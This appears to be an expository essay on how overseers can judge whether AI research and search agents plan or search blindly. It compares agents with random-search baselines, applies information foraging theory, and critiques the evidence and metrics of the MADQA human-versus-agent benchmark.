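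These budgets were not really equal. Li starts the agents' count after fixing the last of four software bugs, when the campaign had already completed more than 7,000 experiments. The best random configurations all used a video network called V-JEPA 2, which the agents had adopted about a week before the count began. Much of their lead may therefore come from this one choice among six options (2.6 bits of information), which earlier trials had helped them make. Li also gives 0.9245 as the best score of the whole campaign and doesn't explain how it fits with the 0.985, so the exact size of the lead is doubtful.

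One search method can lead another simply because it starts from a better configuration. In *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026) used Claude Haiku to choose settings for programs that classify tables of data. The software tried a standard configuration before it consulted the model, and counted that configuration's score as the model's first result. This score averaged 88.7% accuracy, against 83.7% for random search's first result. When random search started from the same configuration, the model led by 0.2 percentage points after two evaluations, had lost its lead by the fifth, and was 0.37 points behind after 12.

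The search space can matter as much. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods on Karpathy's autoresearch task, with 24 hours of training time and three repetitions for each. Some methods could adjust only 14 numbers and options in the training script, while others could edit any of its code. The table shows the average best score for a selection of the nine methods, in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The starting code scored about 0.991.

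| Method | What it could change | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| TPE, a classical method that favours regions where earlier trials did well | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent based on Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Agent based on Qwen3.5-27B | any code | 0.9814 |
| Agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 |

With the same 14 settings, the Qwen agent did worse than random search. It made very small changes and stayed close to where it began (Ferreira and colleagues had switched off the model's extended reasoning). When it could edit the code, it beat random search, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of its choices from that of its greater freedom. TPE uses no knowledge about language models, yet it matched Claude Opus 4.6, so a search can do well by learning from scores alone.

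Random settings are a weak baseline for a language model, which can already propose roughly sensible ones. Independent proposals from the same model are a stricter baseline. Gideoni and colleagues used it on their mathematical problems and on ten machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each competition. Independent proposals matched or beat AIDE in only two of the competitions. The researchers' other simple method, which also gives the model some earlier programs, did so in six, so past results seemed to help here.

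Gideoni and colleagues also measured how much people contribute when they formulate the problem. On one mathematical problem, search had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After they reformulated the problem, every method, including independent sampling, reached 0.3482. An overseer would be wrong to credit the agent with that gain, which came from the people who reformulated the problem.

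A simple script can also beat a model because it explores more. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) hid one tall, narrow peak among seven low ones and let models query the height at 48 points. Their script used four fifths of its queries across the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far. It reached 97% of the maximum height on average, while GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting reached 72%. Models often settled on a low peak and kept measuring around it.

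Splitting the budget into separate runs often helped. In a task with a branching tree of hidden rewards, GPT-5 scored 0.63 with one run of 48 queries and 0.94 with four runs of 12. In principle, splitting can't beat the best possible single run, because one run could make all the same queries. The models evidently used their earlier results so badly that they did better starting over without them.

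When measurements are noisy, an agent also has to decide when to repeat one. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) simulated a laboratory with 160,000 candidate molecules and allowed 60 measurements. On an artificial landscape, a simple script spent 24% of its measurements on repeats and chose a candidate whose value averaged 7.87, out of a possible 8.76. Claude Opus 4.7 spent 75% on repeats, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%. All five models tested made worse final choices than the script, but the script had an advantage because Karim and Keon picked its number of repeats after the runs. On data from a real protein, GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the script, though the margin was uncertain.

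The number of measurements did not reliably show how widely some models had searched. On the protein data, DeepSeek V3.1 used its 60 measurements on an average of only 2.4 different candidates. On the artificial landscape, Gemini 3.1 Pro instead repeated too few measurements, often choosing a candidate after a single lucky reading. Replacing its last round with repeat measurements of its leading candidates recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing badly among them.

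### What a matched random baseline can and cannot show

If random search does as well as an agent with the same budget and starting point, the agent's success is no evidence of foresight, though the agent may still have had some. For example, B would tie with a random search that tried 100 different settings from A's grid, since both would end with the same file. With three runs, random search would find the best setting only 3% of the time. An overseer should therefore compare the agent with random search at several budgets, especially small ones, and repeat both often enough to see how much the results vary.

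An agent that loses to random search may still have planned, but with wrong predictions. The loss does show that its way of choosing what to try didn't help on this task, which is often what the overseer most needs to know.

If the agent repeatedly beats random search with the same options and starting point, its proposals were better than random ones. The comparison can't show why, because random search has neither memory nor foresight, and either could explain the difference. To separate them, the overseer needs a baseline that has the same memory as the agent but no access to the evidence. For B, this could be the same model, prompted many times to suggest a setting without the training log. If it usually suggests dropout at 0.2 anyway, memory is enough to explain B's 6.6 bits.

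## Information foraging as a model of guided search

An agent that follows promising cues and drops a line of work once it stops producing results can beat random search without recalling a solution or looking far ahead. Ecologists developed a theory of this kind of search to explain how animals look for food, and psychologists later applied it to how people look for information. An overseer can use the theory to infer what sensible guided search should look like in a trace.

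### When to leave a patch

Food often comes in patches, such as berry bushes. A bird finds berries quickly when it lands on a bush, then more slowly as it strips the branches. At some point it should fly to another bush, even though it will find no food on the way. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov showed that the bird should leave when its rate of gain on the bush has fallen to the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. This result is called the marginal value theorem.

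Suppose that all bushes are alike, that $g(t)$ is the amount of food the bird has gained after $t$ minutes on one, and that it needs $T$ minutes to reach the next. Its average rate is $R(t) = g(t)/(t+T)$. The best stay $t^*$ is the one at which the slope of $R$ is zero:

$$R'(t) = \frac{g'(t)\,(t+T) - g(t)}{(t+T)^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^*+T}$$

The left side of the last equation is the bird's rate of gain when it leaves, and the right side is its average rate over the whole round. Staying longer raises the average while the left side is larger and lowers it once the left side is smaller.

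Take $g(t) = 10(1-e^{-t/5})$, which means that a bush holds ten units of food and the bird gets about 63% of them in five minutes. The condition becomes

$$e^{t/5} = 1 + \frac{t+T}{5}$$

If travel between bushes takes two minutes, the best stay at each one is about 3.9 minutes, and the bird gains 0.92 units a minute overall. If travel takes ten minutes, the best stay is about 7.5 minutes and the overall rate drops to 0.44. The bird should take more from each bush when the next one is farther away.

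The bird doesn't have to time its departure exactly. With two minutes of travel, a bird that stays for three minutes or five loses less than 2% of its best possible rate, so even good foragers may leave at very different times. The amount of food in the bush matters more. If the bird finds an occasional bush with twice the usual food, it should stay for about 7.4 minutes, because its gain doesn't fall to 0.92 a minute until then. It should leave a bush with half the usual food in less than half a minute.

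The theorem leaves out a good deal, including where the patches lie. Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil still consider its predictions a useful benchmark (*A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*). If an animal departs from those predictions, they infer that something other than efficiency is influencing its behaviour.

### From food to information

In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) applied this reasoning to people. They assumed people try to gain as much valuable information as they can for the resources they use, mostly time. Here, a patch is a cluster of information, such as a website, a folder or a page of search results, and travel is the work of getting to another patch. Patches can contain smaller patches, as a website contains pages. People can also improve a patch before they use it, for example by filtering a list. Pirolli and Card call this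 enrichment.

People usually can't see what a patch contains until they open it, so they estimate its value from cues such as a link's wording or the snippet under a search result. Pirolli and Card call these cues information scent. Scent can mislead, and Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour (2024) point out in *Revisiting Human Information Foraging* that foraging is efficient only when the searcher's estimates of cost and value are accurate.

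The theory also covers the choice of which items to pursue, known as the diet. Whether a less valuable item is worth pursuing depends on how common the better items are, regardless of how common it is itself. Suppose a researcher needs 10 minutes to find a relevant paper and 20 to read it, and gets six useful facts from it, or 0.2 facts a minute. A blog post takes five minutes to read and yields half a fact on average, or 0.1 a minute, so the researcher should ignore blog posts. If papers became so rare that each took 70 minutes to find, the rate from papers would fall to 0.07 and the posts would be worth reading.

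### A model of web browsing

Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, turned the theory into a program that imitates a person browsing the web. The program starts by calculating the scent of each link from its words. If $G$ is the set of words in the user's goal and $L$ the set of words in the link, the scent is

$$IS(G,L) = \sum_{i \in G}\ \sum_{j \in L} W_j\, S_{ji}$$

Here $S_{ji}$ measures how much more often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other in ordinary text than they would by chance. $W_j$ is the attention given to word $j$, and it shrinks as the link gets longer. For someone who wants medical treatments for cancer, a link with the words "cell", "patient", "dose" and "beam" has a strong scent, though it shares no word with the goal.

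The program then chooses among the links with some randomness. The probability that it picks link $n$ is

$$\Pr(n) = \frac{e^{IS(n)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{IS(j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. With $\tau = 1$ and two links whose scents are 3 and 2, it picks the stronger one 73% of the time.

The first version of SNIF-ACT evaluates every link on a page before choosing one. The second reads links from the top and decides after each whether to read another, click the best one so far or go back. Reading on becomes less attractive with each link it reads. The value of going back is the average scent of earlier pages, minus the average scent of the links read on the current page, minus a fixed penalty.

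Fu and Pirolli give an example in which earlier pages had an average scent of 10 and the cost of going back is 5. The links on the current page have scents of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for the rest. After the program reads one link, going back has a value of −5. After four links the value is −2, and the program is more likely to click the best link than to read on. If it reads eight links without clicking, the value rises to 0.5 and going back becomes the most likely action. The rule resembles Charnov's because the program leaves when the average scent of the links it has read falls far enough below that of earlier pages, and a higher cost of going back makes it stay longer.

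Fu and Pirolli tested the first version against records of four people who each did two tasks, such as finding where to buy a set of film posters. The records included keystrokes, eye movements and what the people said as they worked. Software showed the program the same page as the person, compared their choices, and then moved the program to wherever the person had gone. Of 91 clicks, 19 went to the link with the strongest scent and 15 to the second strongest, while only two went to the first link on the page. The average scent of pages also fell before people left a site, but there were too few departures for the fall to be statistically significant.

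Fu and Pirolli tested the second version using 590 sessions by 74 people on Yahoo's help pages and a company's internal website. They compared how often people and each program clicked each link. The table shows the share of the variation in people's clicks that each program accounted for ($R^2$).

| Program | Yahoo help pages | Company website |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of when to click based on position only | 0.45 | 0.03 |
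| SNIF-ACT 1.0, which evaluates every link | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| SNIF-ACT 2.0, which stops at a good enough link | 0.91 | 0.69 |

SNIF-ACT 2.0 also predicted which pages people would go back from, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 on Yahoo and 0.73 on the company website. These are good results for a program whose word associations came from large collections of text rather than the users' clicks. But the test was fairly lenient, because Fu and Pirolli left out the least visited 30% of pages and returned the program to the person's path after every choice, so its mistakes couldn't accumulate.

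When SNIF-ACT 2.0 browsed freely, it succeeded less often than people on 11 of the 12 tasks that at least one person had solved. People may have understood the links better, or they may have planned, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. On the four tasks that nobody solved, SNIF-ACT 2.0 never succeeded, but the first version found the right page in 7% to 24% of its runs. Some of those pages were probably behind links near the bottom of a page, which a searcher seldom reaches if it settles for a good enough link.

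### How people find their way through Wikipedia

SNIF-ACT's users were looking for answers, and there was no single best route to compare their paths with. In *Human Wayfinding in Information Networks* (2012), West and Leskovec studied a task that does have one. Players of their online game, Wikispeedia, try to get from one given Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible, and can see only the links on the current page. The game uses a school edition of Wikipedia with about 4,600 articles.

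West and Leskovec analysed more than 30,000 completed games. The shortest possible routes averaged 2.9 clicks, while players' routes averaged 4.9 clicks without detours and 5.8 with them. Players abandoned 54% of all games and tended to give up on the long ones, so the averages for completed games make them look more efficient than they were. If nobody had given up, the average would have been an estimated 8.9 clicks.

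One player had to get from the dik-dik, a small antelope, to Albert Einstein. The player went to "Water", then "Electron", then "Atom". The expected link wasn't there, so the player went back and reached Einstein through "Quantum mechanics". A shorter route goes from "Water" to "Germany" to Einstein.

This game was typical in several ways. People usually began by jumping to a hub, an article with many links. In games that could be won in three clicks, the starting article had about 30 links on average, and the next one had 80 to 100. People then chose articles increasingly close in subject to the target. On the shortest routes, the second article had about 20 fewer links than the hubs in the best human games. These routes also approached the target's subject less steadily and often went through articles that no player had chosen.

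Staying close to the target's subject was easy but often slow. Players who made their last two clicks within the target's category needed 12% more extra clicks than average. Those who used the most popular route through other categories, often geography, needed 18% fewer. Players also overlooked links they weren't expecting. When the current page linked directly to the target, they took that link only 83% of the time.

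### Efficient search without looking ahead

The players' short routes could come from planning, since a person can think of a chain of articles before the first click. To test whether the task requires planning, West and Leskovec (2012), in *Automatic Versus Human Navigation in Information Networks*, wrote programs that choose each click without considering later ones. At each page, a program scores every link on simple measures, such as how similar the linked article's text is to the target's and how many links that article has. It follows the link with the highest score and goes back only when it has already visited every article the page links to.

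On the same 1,200 pairs of articles, people needed about twice as many clicks as the shortest route, and the best programs about 1.5 times as many. People took more than twice the shortest route in 29% of cases, compared with about 7% for the best program. But a program's worst searches could cover nearly the whole network. Even after a correction for the games people abandoned, people were more likely than the program to have finished once a search passed about nine clicks. West and Leskovec hypothesize that people make rough plans with backup options, which keep them from getting completely lost but make them miss shortcuts.

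The comparison somewhat favored the programs, which read every link and used similarity scores calculated from the text of articles they had not yet opened. They had also learned from earlier searches how much weight to give each measure. Still, they found short routes without planning them, and an agent could do the same.

Leaving at the right time doesn't require looking ahead either. Suppose a bird remembers only its average rate of gain on the last bush, including travel time, and leaves each bush when its current rate of gain falls to that average. In the example with two minutes of travel, a bird that starts with a poor guess of 0.5 units a minute will stay on the first bush for 6.9 minutes, on the second for 4.3 and on the third for 3.9, which is the best possible stay. It does this without ever comparing two future courses of action. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process*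 (2018) points out that the marginal value theorem doesn't explain how an animal reaches its decision, and proposes a model in which the animal gathers evidence about a patch until it has enough to leave.

Consistently good foraging therefore rules out blind search, because a blind searcher ignores both cues and yields, but it doesn't prove planning. An agent can score scent by word association alone, without any idea of what the page will contain or what to do there. The distinction is small, since one could also treat scent as a prediction about what lies behind a link, and choosing by scent as planning one step ahead.

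The same doubt applies to Agent B's first run, since dropout would have a strong scent for any model that treated overfitting as likely. To test for longer lookahead, an overseer needs a task in which the strongest cue is misleading, as when the larger network raises the loss before lowering it.

### What to look for in a trace

To apply the theory to a research agent, an overseer first has to decide what counts as a patch. It could be a website, the results of one query, or a group of related experiments, such as all runs that adjust the learning rate. The overseer should decide this before reading the trace, because almost any sequence of actions will look like foraging if the overseer defines the patches afterwards.

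A forager should stay longer in rich patches than in poor ones, and its recent gain should be about the same each time it leaves. Agent A spent 20 runs on each learning rate regardless of the results, as a fixed sweep would. A scaffold rule such as "change the subject after five failures" can imitate the foraging pattern. Noise can also make a patch seem depleted, because with random variation alone, the best score so far rises quickly at first and then slowly, even if none of the changes has any effect.

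If an agent's search is guided, its choices should follow the cues it saw. The overseer can rank the options the agent saw by their scent and count how often it took the highest, as Fu and Pirolli did. The overseer also needs to check position, because search engines put the most relevant results first, and an agent that always opens the top result may not be reading the titles at all. Shuffling the results would show whether the agent is following the titles or the order. If its choices do follow cues, the overseer can also infer its goal from them. After three clicks in Wikispeedia, a program by West and Leskovec could pick the player's real target from two candidates 80% of the time.

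The most informative signature is a change in behaviour when switching takes more or fewer steps, because the overseer can test for it by experiment. Suppose each new query now uses five steps of the budget, and the agent knows it. A forager should read further into each list of results before writing another query, just as the bird should stay for 7.5 minutes instead of 3.9. An agent with a fixed routine will carry on as before. An overseer could also have people and agents search the same documents and look for these signatures in both, or look for them in the network's internal activity.

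### Training and evaluating agents as foragers

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, used the theory to train a language model to search. Most earlier methods rewarded only the final answer. Their method, InForage, also rewards the model for finding useful documents on the way and penalises long searches. The reward for a search of $T$ steps is

$$R = \beta^{\max(0,\,T-2)}\,\left(R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha R_{\text{gain}}\right)$$

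where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ scores the answer, $R_{\text{gain}}$ is the share of the necessary documents that the model found, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ lie between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.9$, for example, a model that finds everything and answers correctly in four steps earns 1.22. The same success in ten steps earns 0.65, and a wrong answer after finding everything in four steps earns 0.41.

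To calculate $R_{\text{gain}}$, the trainers must know which documents are needed to answer each question. Qian and Liu had annotators record 500 searches by hand, then used GPT-4o to bring the total to 20,000. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and tested it on eight sets of questions. It gave exactly the right answer 41.0% of the time on average, against 35.6% for the best competing method. Part of this lead came from Qian and Liu's own question set, which resembled some of the model's training examples. On the five sets it had not trained on, it led the same method by about four points on average.

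Removing the reward for useful documents lowered the scores, so rewarding good foraging helped. But a model can earn this reward without looking ahead, by learning which kinds of query usually turn up useful documents.

*A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry et al., 2026) proposes a way to compare search strategies by describing every search as a sequence of two kinds of action. "Select" means reading the next document in an existing list of results, and "spawn" means creating a new list, usually with a new query, and reading its first document. A strategy is a rule for choosing between these actions. Its score is the total value of what it finds, $\sum_t w(t)\,r_t$, where $r_t$ is the value of the document read at step $t$ and $w(t)$ can give more weight to early finds. Select and spawn correspond to a forager's choices to stay or leave, so an overseer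 could label the steps of an agent's trace in the same way.

Huo and colleagues tried several strategies, using GPT-5 to write queries and GPT-4o-mini to judge documents. The most successful strategy was to write a batch of queries at the start, keep reading a list of results while it supplied relevant documents, and move to the next list after an irrelevant one. When searches stopped only after a long run of irrelevant documents, this strategy found more relevant documents than the others with all four retrieval methods tested. It also read more documents, because each relevant one restarted the count of irrelevant ones, but it still produced the best overall result when the number of documents was fixed. Its rule for moving between lists uses only the last result and involves no lookahead.

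### When every query costs the same

Huo and colleagues measure effort by the number of documents read and don't count retrieval. A new query then takes no more effort than reading on, so the travel time in Charnov's theorem is zero. With no travel time, the bird's best stay would also be zero, so it should take the first berry from each bush and leave. With six seconds of travel, it should stay for about a minute. The theorem still holds, but it is little help in understanding an agent that can make any query with equal effort, and an overseer shouldn't take rapid switching by such an agent as a sign of aimlessness.

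Even then, new queries often return documents that the agent has already read, and good new queries eventually run out. For experiments, travel is the extra work of switching to a new idea, such as writing and debugging its code. A 40-minute validation run doesn't count, because it takes just as long whether the agent stays with its idea or tries another.

Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour raise a different difficulty about chatbot users. A conversation is one long patch that grows with every question, and it shows no alternatives, so the user can't tell what else was available or how much effort it would have taken to reach. They present these points as hypotheses, but they note that earlier research on screen readers had already found an environment in which people didn't follow scent. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026), in *Information Farming*, go further and argue that people with generative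 AI increasingly grow information instead of gathering it. Users write a prompt, then refine and correct the output, so they spend most of their effort shaping one patch instead of travelling between several. A research agent likewise produces new information when it designs an experiment.

The most important objection for recognising planning is that facts may be worthless until the last one arrives, whereas each berry has value on its own. Qian and Liu give the example of someone who asks whether they need a visa for a conference. The agent must first find out where the conference is, which doesn't answer the question by itself. Similarly, an agent that spends 30 runs building a measuring tool may show no improvement in its score until the tool is ready. By the marginal value theorem, it should have given up on the tool long before then. If it stayed because it foresaw what the tool would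 make possible, it was planning well, even though its trace would look like bad foraging.

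## Effort and accuracy when people and agents search the same documents

An agent's search is easier to judge when compared with a person's search for the same thing using the same tools. Researchers at the data company Snowflake and several universities made this comparison in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (March 2026). They found that the best agent answered as many questions correctly as people did, but concluded that agents "rely on brute-force search to compensate for weak strategic planning". Their unusually detailed data support a weaker conclusion.

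### One collection and one search tool

The MADQA benchmark has 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF documents, which total 18,619 pages and include tax filings, court papers and restaurant menus. About one in six questions needs evidence from more than one page. One asks for Minnesota's total excess permit revenue from 2014 to 2019. No single report covers all six years, so the searcher has to find two reports and add up the figures.

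People and agents answered the same 500 test questions using BM25, a keyword search method that ranks pages by how often they contain the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. Agents received images of the five top-ranked pages and had at most ten rounds in which to either search or answer. People searched through a web page that logged every query and page view. They could also leaf through any PDF they had found, whereas an agent saw more pages only if a new query returned them.

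### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

People scored 82.2%, and so did the best agent, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro from late 2025. But they often succeeded on different questions. People alone solved 54 questions and the agent alone solved 53, so their results agreed on the other 393, or 78.6%. To see how much of that agreement is more than coincidence, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

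Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two searchers' mistakes were independent. If partly correct answers count as correct, each searcher was right about 83% of the time, so $p_e$ is about 71%. These counts give a kappa of about 0.25, and the published figure is 0.24. A kappa of 1 would mean that the two searchers succeeded on exactly the same questions. Pairs of agents with similar accuracy reached about 0.43.

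This suggests that people and agents have different weaknesses, but two features of the study make the contrast hard to interpret. The study had only one set of human answers, so nobody knows how well two people would have agreed. If many human errors were lapses of attention, two people might also have had a low kappa. The researchers also chose the test questions based on how 16 models did on them. They reserved 100 of the 500 places for questions that at most one model had solved, and filled the rest with questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. That favours questions on which models succeed and fail together, which would raise agreement among models but not between models and people.

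When people were given the right pages, they scored 99.4%, which was 17.2 percentage points higher than when they had to search. The researchers attribute this gap to the difficulty of finding evidence. However, 9.4% of people's answers in the search condition were wrong even though they cited at least one of the right pages. One participant found an employer's dress code and listed the trousers it permits, when the question asked which it forbids. Some of these people may have missed a second page they needed, but others misread what they had found. Being given the right pages probably helped people concentrate as well as saving them the search.

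### What happens at the first step

The main evidence for brute force is a graph of accuracy against the number of steps allowed. With one step allowed, people answered about 50% of the questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro about 12%. Snowflake's *Accuracy at What Cost?* (2026), a summary of the study for a general audience, describes these figures as the share of questions each solved on the first query.

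The agent's algorithm makes this reading doubtful. Each round contains either a search or an answer, and the scaffold forces an answer in the last round. With a limit of one round, the agent therefore has to answer without searching. In a separate test, six models guessed the answers without any documents and got between 9% and 15% right, so Gemini 3 Pro's 12% is what one would expect from guessing.

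The researchers may instead have drawn the graph from complete ten-round runs by counting the correct answers an agent had given by each step. If a step means a search, the 12% would be the questions Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly after only one search. A run in which it found the answer on its first search but searched again to check it would count as a failure at step one. The graph would then show how soon the agent stopped, but would be weak evidence of how good its first query was.

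The logs provide a more direct measure, which is how often the first query found the right document. It did so about 80% of the time for people and about 70% for Gemini 3 Pro. Most other agents did worse. People's advantage over Gemini 3 Pro is real, but far smaller than the gap between 50% and 12%. People had to recover from a failed first query on 118 questions, and most agents on 250 to 380. After such a failure, people, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still found the document more than 90% of the time, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12% for GPT-4.1 Nano.

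Snowflake also reports that agents worked roughly five times as hard as people. *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections* (Borchmann, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2026), a conference talk on the benchmark, repeats the figure. The figure compares the "up to 9 rounds" that agents needed with the one or two that people typically needed, and a maximum for one group and a typical value for the other don't give a ratio of effort. Counting rounds also understates the work of a person who searches once and then leafs through thirty pages.

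The step limit also affects comparisons between agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro at limits of three steps or fewer, and Gemini overtook it only at higher limits. An overseer who compares two agents at a single step limit may therefore pick the wrong one for a job with a different limit.

### How much agents change their queries

An agent whose first query fails can make a small change to the wording or try something quite different. To measure the change, the researchers used software that turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings point in similar directions. For a question on which the agent made $k$ queries $q_1, \ldots, q_k$, the average change is

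$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\bigl(1-\cos(q_i,\,q_{i+1})\bigr)$$

An agent that repeats the same query scores zero for query change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a typical score of 0.38, while GPT-4.1 Nano, which hardly changed its queries, had 0.10. Agents that changed their queries more tended to be more accurate.

This fits the idea that stronger agents recognise when a line of search has failed and leave it, as foraging theory recommends. But an agent that jumped to a random topic after every failure would also score high. More capable models may well be better at both varying their queries and reading tables, so the larger changes may not be what makes them accurate. An overseer could learn more by checking whether the size of the change depends on the search results. If an agent rewrites its query just as drastically after a nearly successful search as after a useless one, it isn't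 using what it found.

### The cumulative difference curve

The researchers also wanted to know whether agents spend their effort on questions they can solve. They sort the questions from least effort to most, usually measured in steps. Let $y_j$ be 1 if the $j$-th answer in this order is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\bar{y}$ be the overall accuracy on $N$ questions. The cumulative difference curve starts at $D_0 = 0$ and continues with

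$$D_k = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-\bar{y})$$

It rises where the agent does better than its own average and falls where it does worse. The Kuiper statistic is the distance between the curve's highest and lowest points:

$$K = \max_k D_k - \min_k D_k$$

Suppose an agent answers ten questions, using one search on the first, two on the second, and so on, and gets six right. Each right answer raises the curve by 0.4, and each wrong one lowers it by 0.6.

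| Searches used | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Curve $D_k$ | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

The highest point is 1.6 and the lowest is 0, so $K = 1.6$. If the agent had got the same number right but in the order 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the curve would have ranged from −0.2 to 0.6, and $K$ would have been 0.8.

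The researchers treat a low value as better, but how low is low? The largest possible value occurs when all the right answers come first. There are $N\bar{y}$ of them, and each raises the curve by $1-\bar{y}$, so

$$K_{\max} = N\,\bar{y}\,(1-\bar{y})$$

which is 2.4 for the ten questions. No other order can exceed this, because the curve's total rise and its total fall both equal $N\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$.

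Even if effort had nothing to do with accuracy, $K$ would not be zero, since right and wrong answers would still cluster by chance. In a random order, each question moves the curve by an amount with variance $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, and the curve has to end at zero. For large $N$ it behaves like a random path tied down at both ends (a Brownian bridge), whose range averages $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25, in standard units. The value to expect by chance is therefore

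$$K_{\text{chance}} \approx 1.25\sqrt{N\,\bar{y}\,(1-\bar{y})}$$

For the ten invented questions, this gives about 1.9. The approximation is rough with so few questions, but 1.6 is clearly no evidence that longer searches went worse.

The table below applies both formulas to some published results. All the agents used the keyword search except the one marked "whole collection". That one is a recursive language model, which loads all the documents as data and writes code to split them and pass the pieces to further calls of the model.

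| Searcher | Accuracy | Kuiper | Expected by chance | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2% | 14.6 | 11 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, whole collection | 73.8% | 22.9 | 12 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 25.8 | 11 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 19.5% | 28.6 | 11 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 35.1 | 11 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 52.6 | 12 | 87 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66.9% | 73.2 | 13 | 111 |

The value for people, 14.6, is close to chance. A random order would produce a value at least that high about 6% of the time, so the number of steps a person took is a poor guide to whether the answer was right. The agents' values are well above chance, which means their long searches failed more often than their short ones.

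### What a low value can mean

GPT-4.1 Nano gave no answer to 48.2% of the questions, yet it has a lower, and therefore better, Kuiper statistic than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was four times as accurate. GPT-4.1 Nano did poorly at nearly every level of effort, so its curve stayed fairly flat. The researchers acknowledge that a low value can come either from stopping at the right time or from performing equally well at all levels of effort, and they recommend reading it together with accuracy. An overseer who took a low value as a sign of planning would wrongly rank GPT-4.1 Nano above Claude Sonnet 4.5.

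A high value is ambiguous as well. An agent that answers easy questions after one search, works longer on hard ones, and solves half of those is spending its effort sensibly, but this puts most of the right answers first and so raises $K$. Snowflake's summary describes a well-calibrated system as one that is most accurate where it makes the least effort, which is the same pattern. An agent that got all its quick answers wrong and all its slow ones right would also reach the maximum, because $K$ doesn't depend on whether accuracy rises or falls with effort.

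The Gemini 3 Pro agent with access to the whole collection had the lowest $K$ in the study. This is hard to reconcile with the brute-force interpretation, because agents with that access were the most wasteful. The one based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed over 270 million tokens, cost about $850, and was ten points less accurate than the same model with keyword search. For GPT-5.2, $K$ fell from 64.8 with keyword search to 30.0 with access to the whole collection. $K$ therefore doesn't measure how much material an agent works through.

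Some of the difference may also come from how steps are counted. A single step can contain one query and five page images, or a piece of code that starts many further calls to the model. The researchers warn that Kuiper values are easiest to compare between agents that use the same tools. They recalculated some values using tokens or time instead of steps, and the value for GPT-5.2 with the whole collection ranged from 21.1 to 31.2. Ties are a smaller problem. An agent limited to ten steps has at most ten different step counts for 500 questions, and the definition doesn't fix the order of questions with equal counts, even though that order can change $K$.

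### Why an agent might keep searching

The researchers observed that agents often kept making small changes to failing queries and spent effort on questions they never solved. Poor planning could cause this, but so could several features of the test.

Agents were told that the answer "is definitely in the documents" and that they should try other terms if a search returned nothing, so an agent that kept going for ten rounds was following instructions. Continuing also carried no penalty for the agent, since accuracy didn't depend on the number of rounds, while a person who kept searching was using up their own time. The median human answer took two minutes. In addition, 100 of the test questions were included because almost no model had solved them, so some long agent searches were bound to end in failure. Strict scoring had made some of these questions look harder than they were, but 8.4%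 of the test questions still had a failure rate above 90% across systems in the final analysis.

Longer searches also often improve accuracy. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) tests whether agents can find the item that a remark in a conversation refers to. In 70% to 92% of the stronger models' failures, the agent never came across the right item. When it did come across the item, it chose correctly 87% to 91% of the time. Several agents stopped making progress after a few tool calls. Gemini 3 Flash explored more widely and did better overall, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 made far fewer calls and was slightly less accurate. An overseer who penalised long searches on this task would favour agents that give up too early.

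Searches can also fail because of the search tool. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), GPT-5 answered 58.3% of research questions correctly with an existing keyword-search setup, and 74.6% with a keyword-search setup that had better settings, longer result lists and a different agent loop. A trace from the first setup would have contained many failed searches that had little to do with how the model chose its queries.

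MADQA's best agents were not using brute force. Gemini 3 Pro's first query found the right document about 70% of the time, while five pages drawn at random would include one from a given document of average length only about 0.6% of the time. Some of this success is due to the search tool, because the words of the question may be enough to find many documents. The experiments in *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) include a way to separate the agent's contribution from the search tool's. The software always uses the user's original question as the first query, whatever the agent proposes, and the agent can choose its own wording only after that. Running MADQA this way, for people as well as agents, would show what each does with identical first results.

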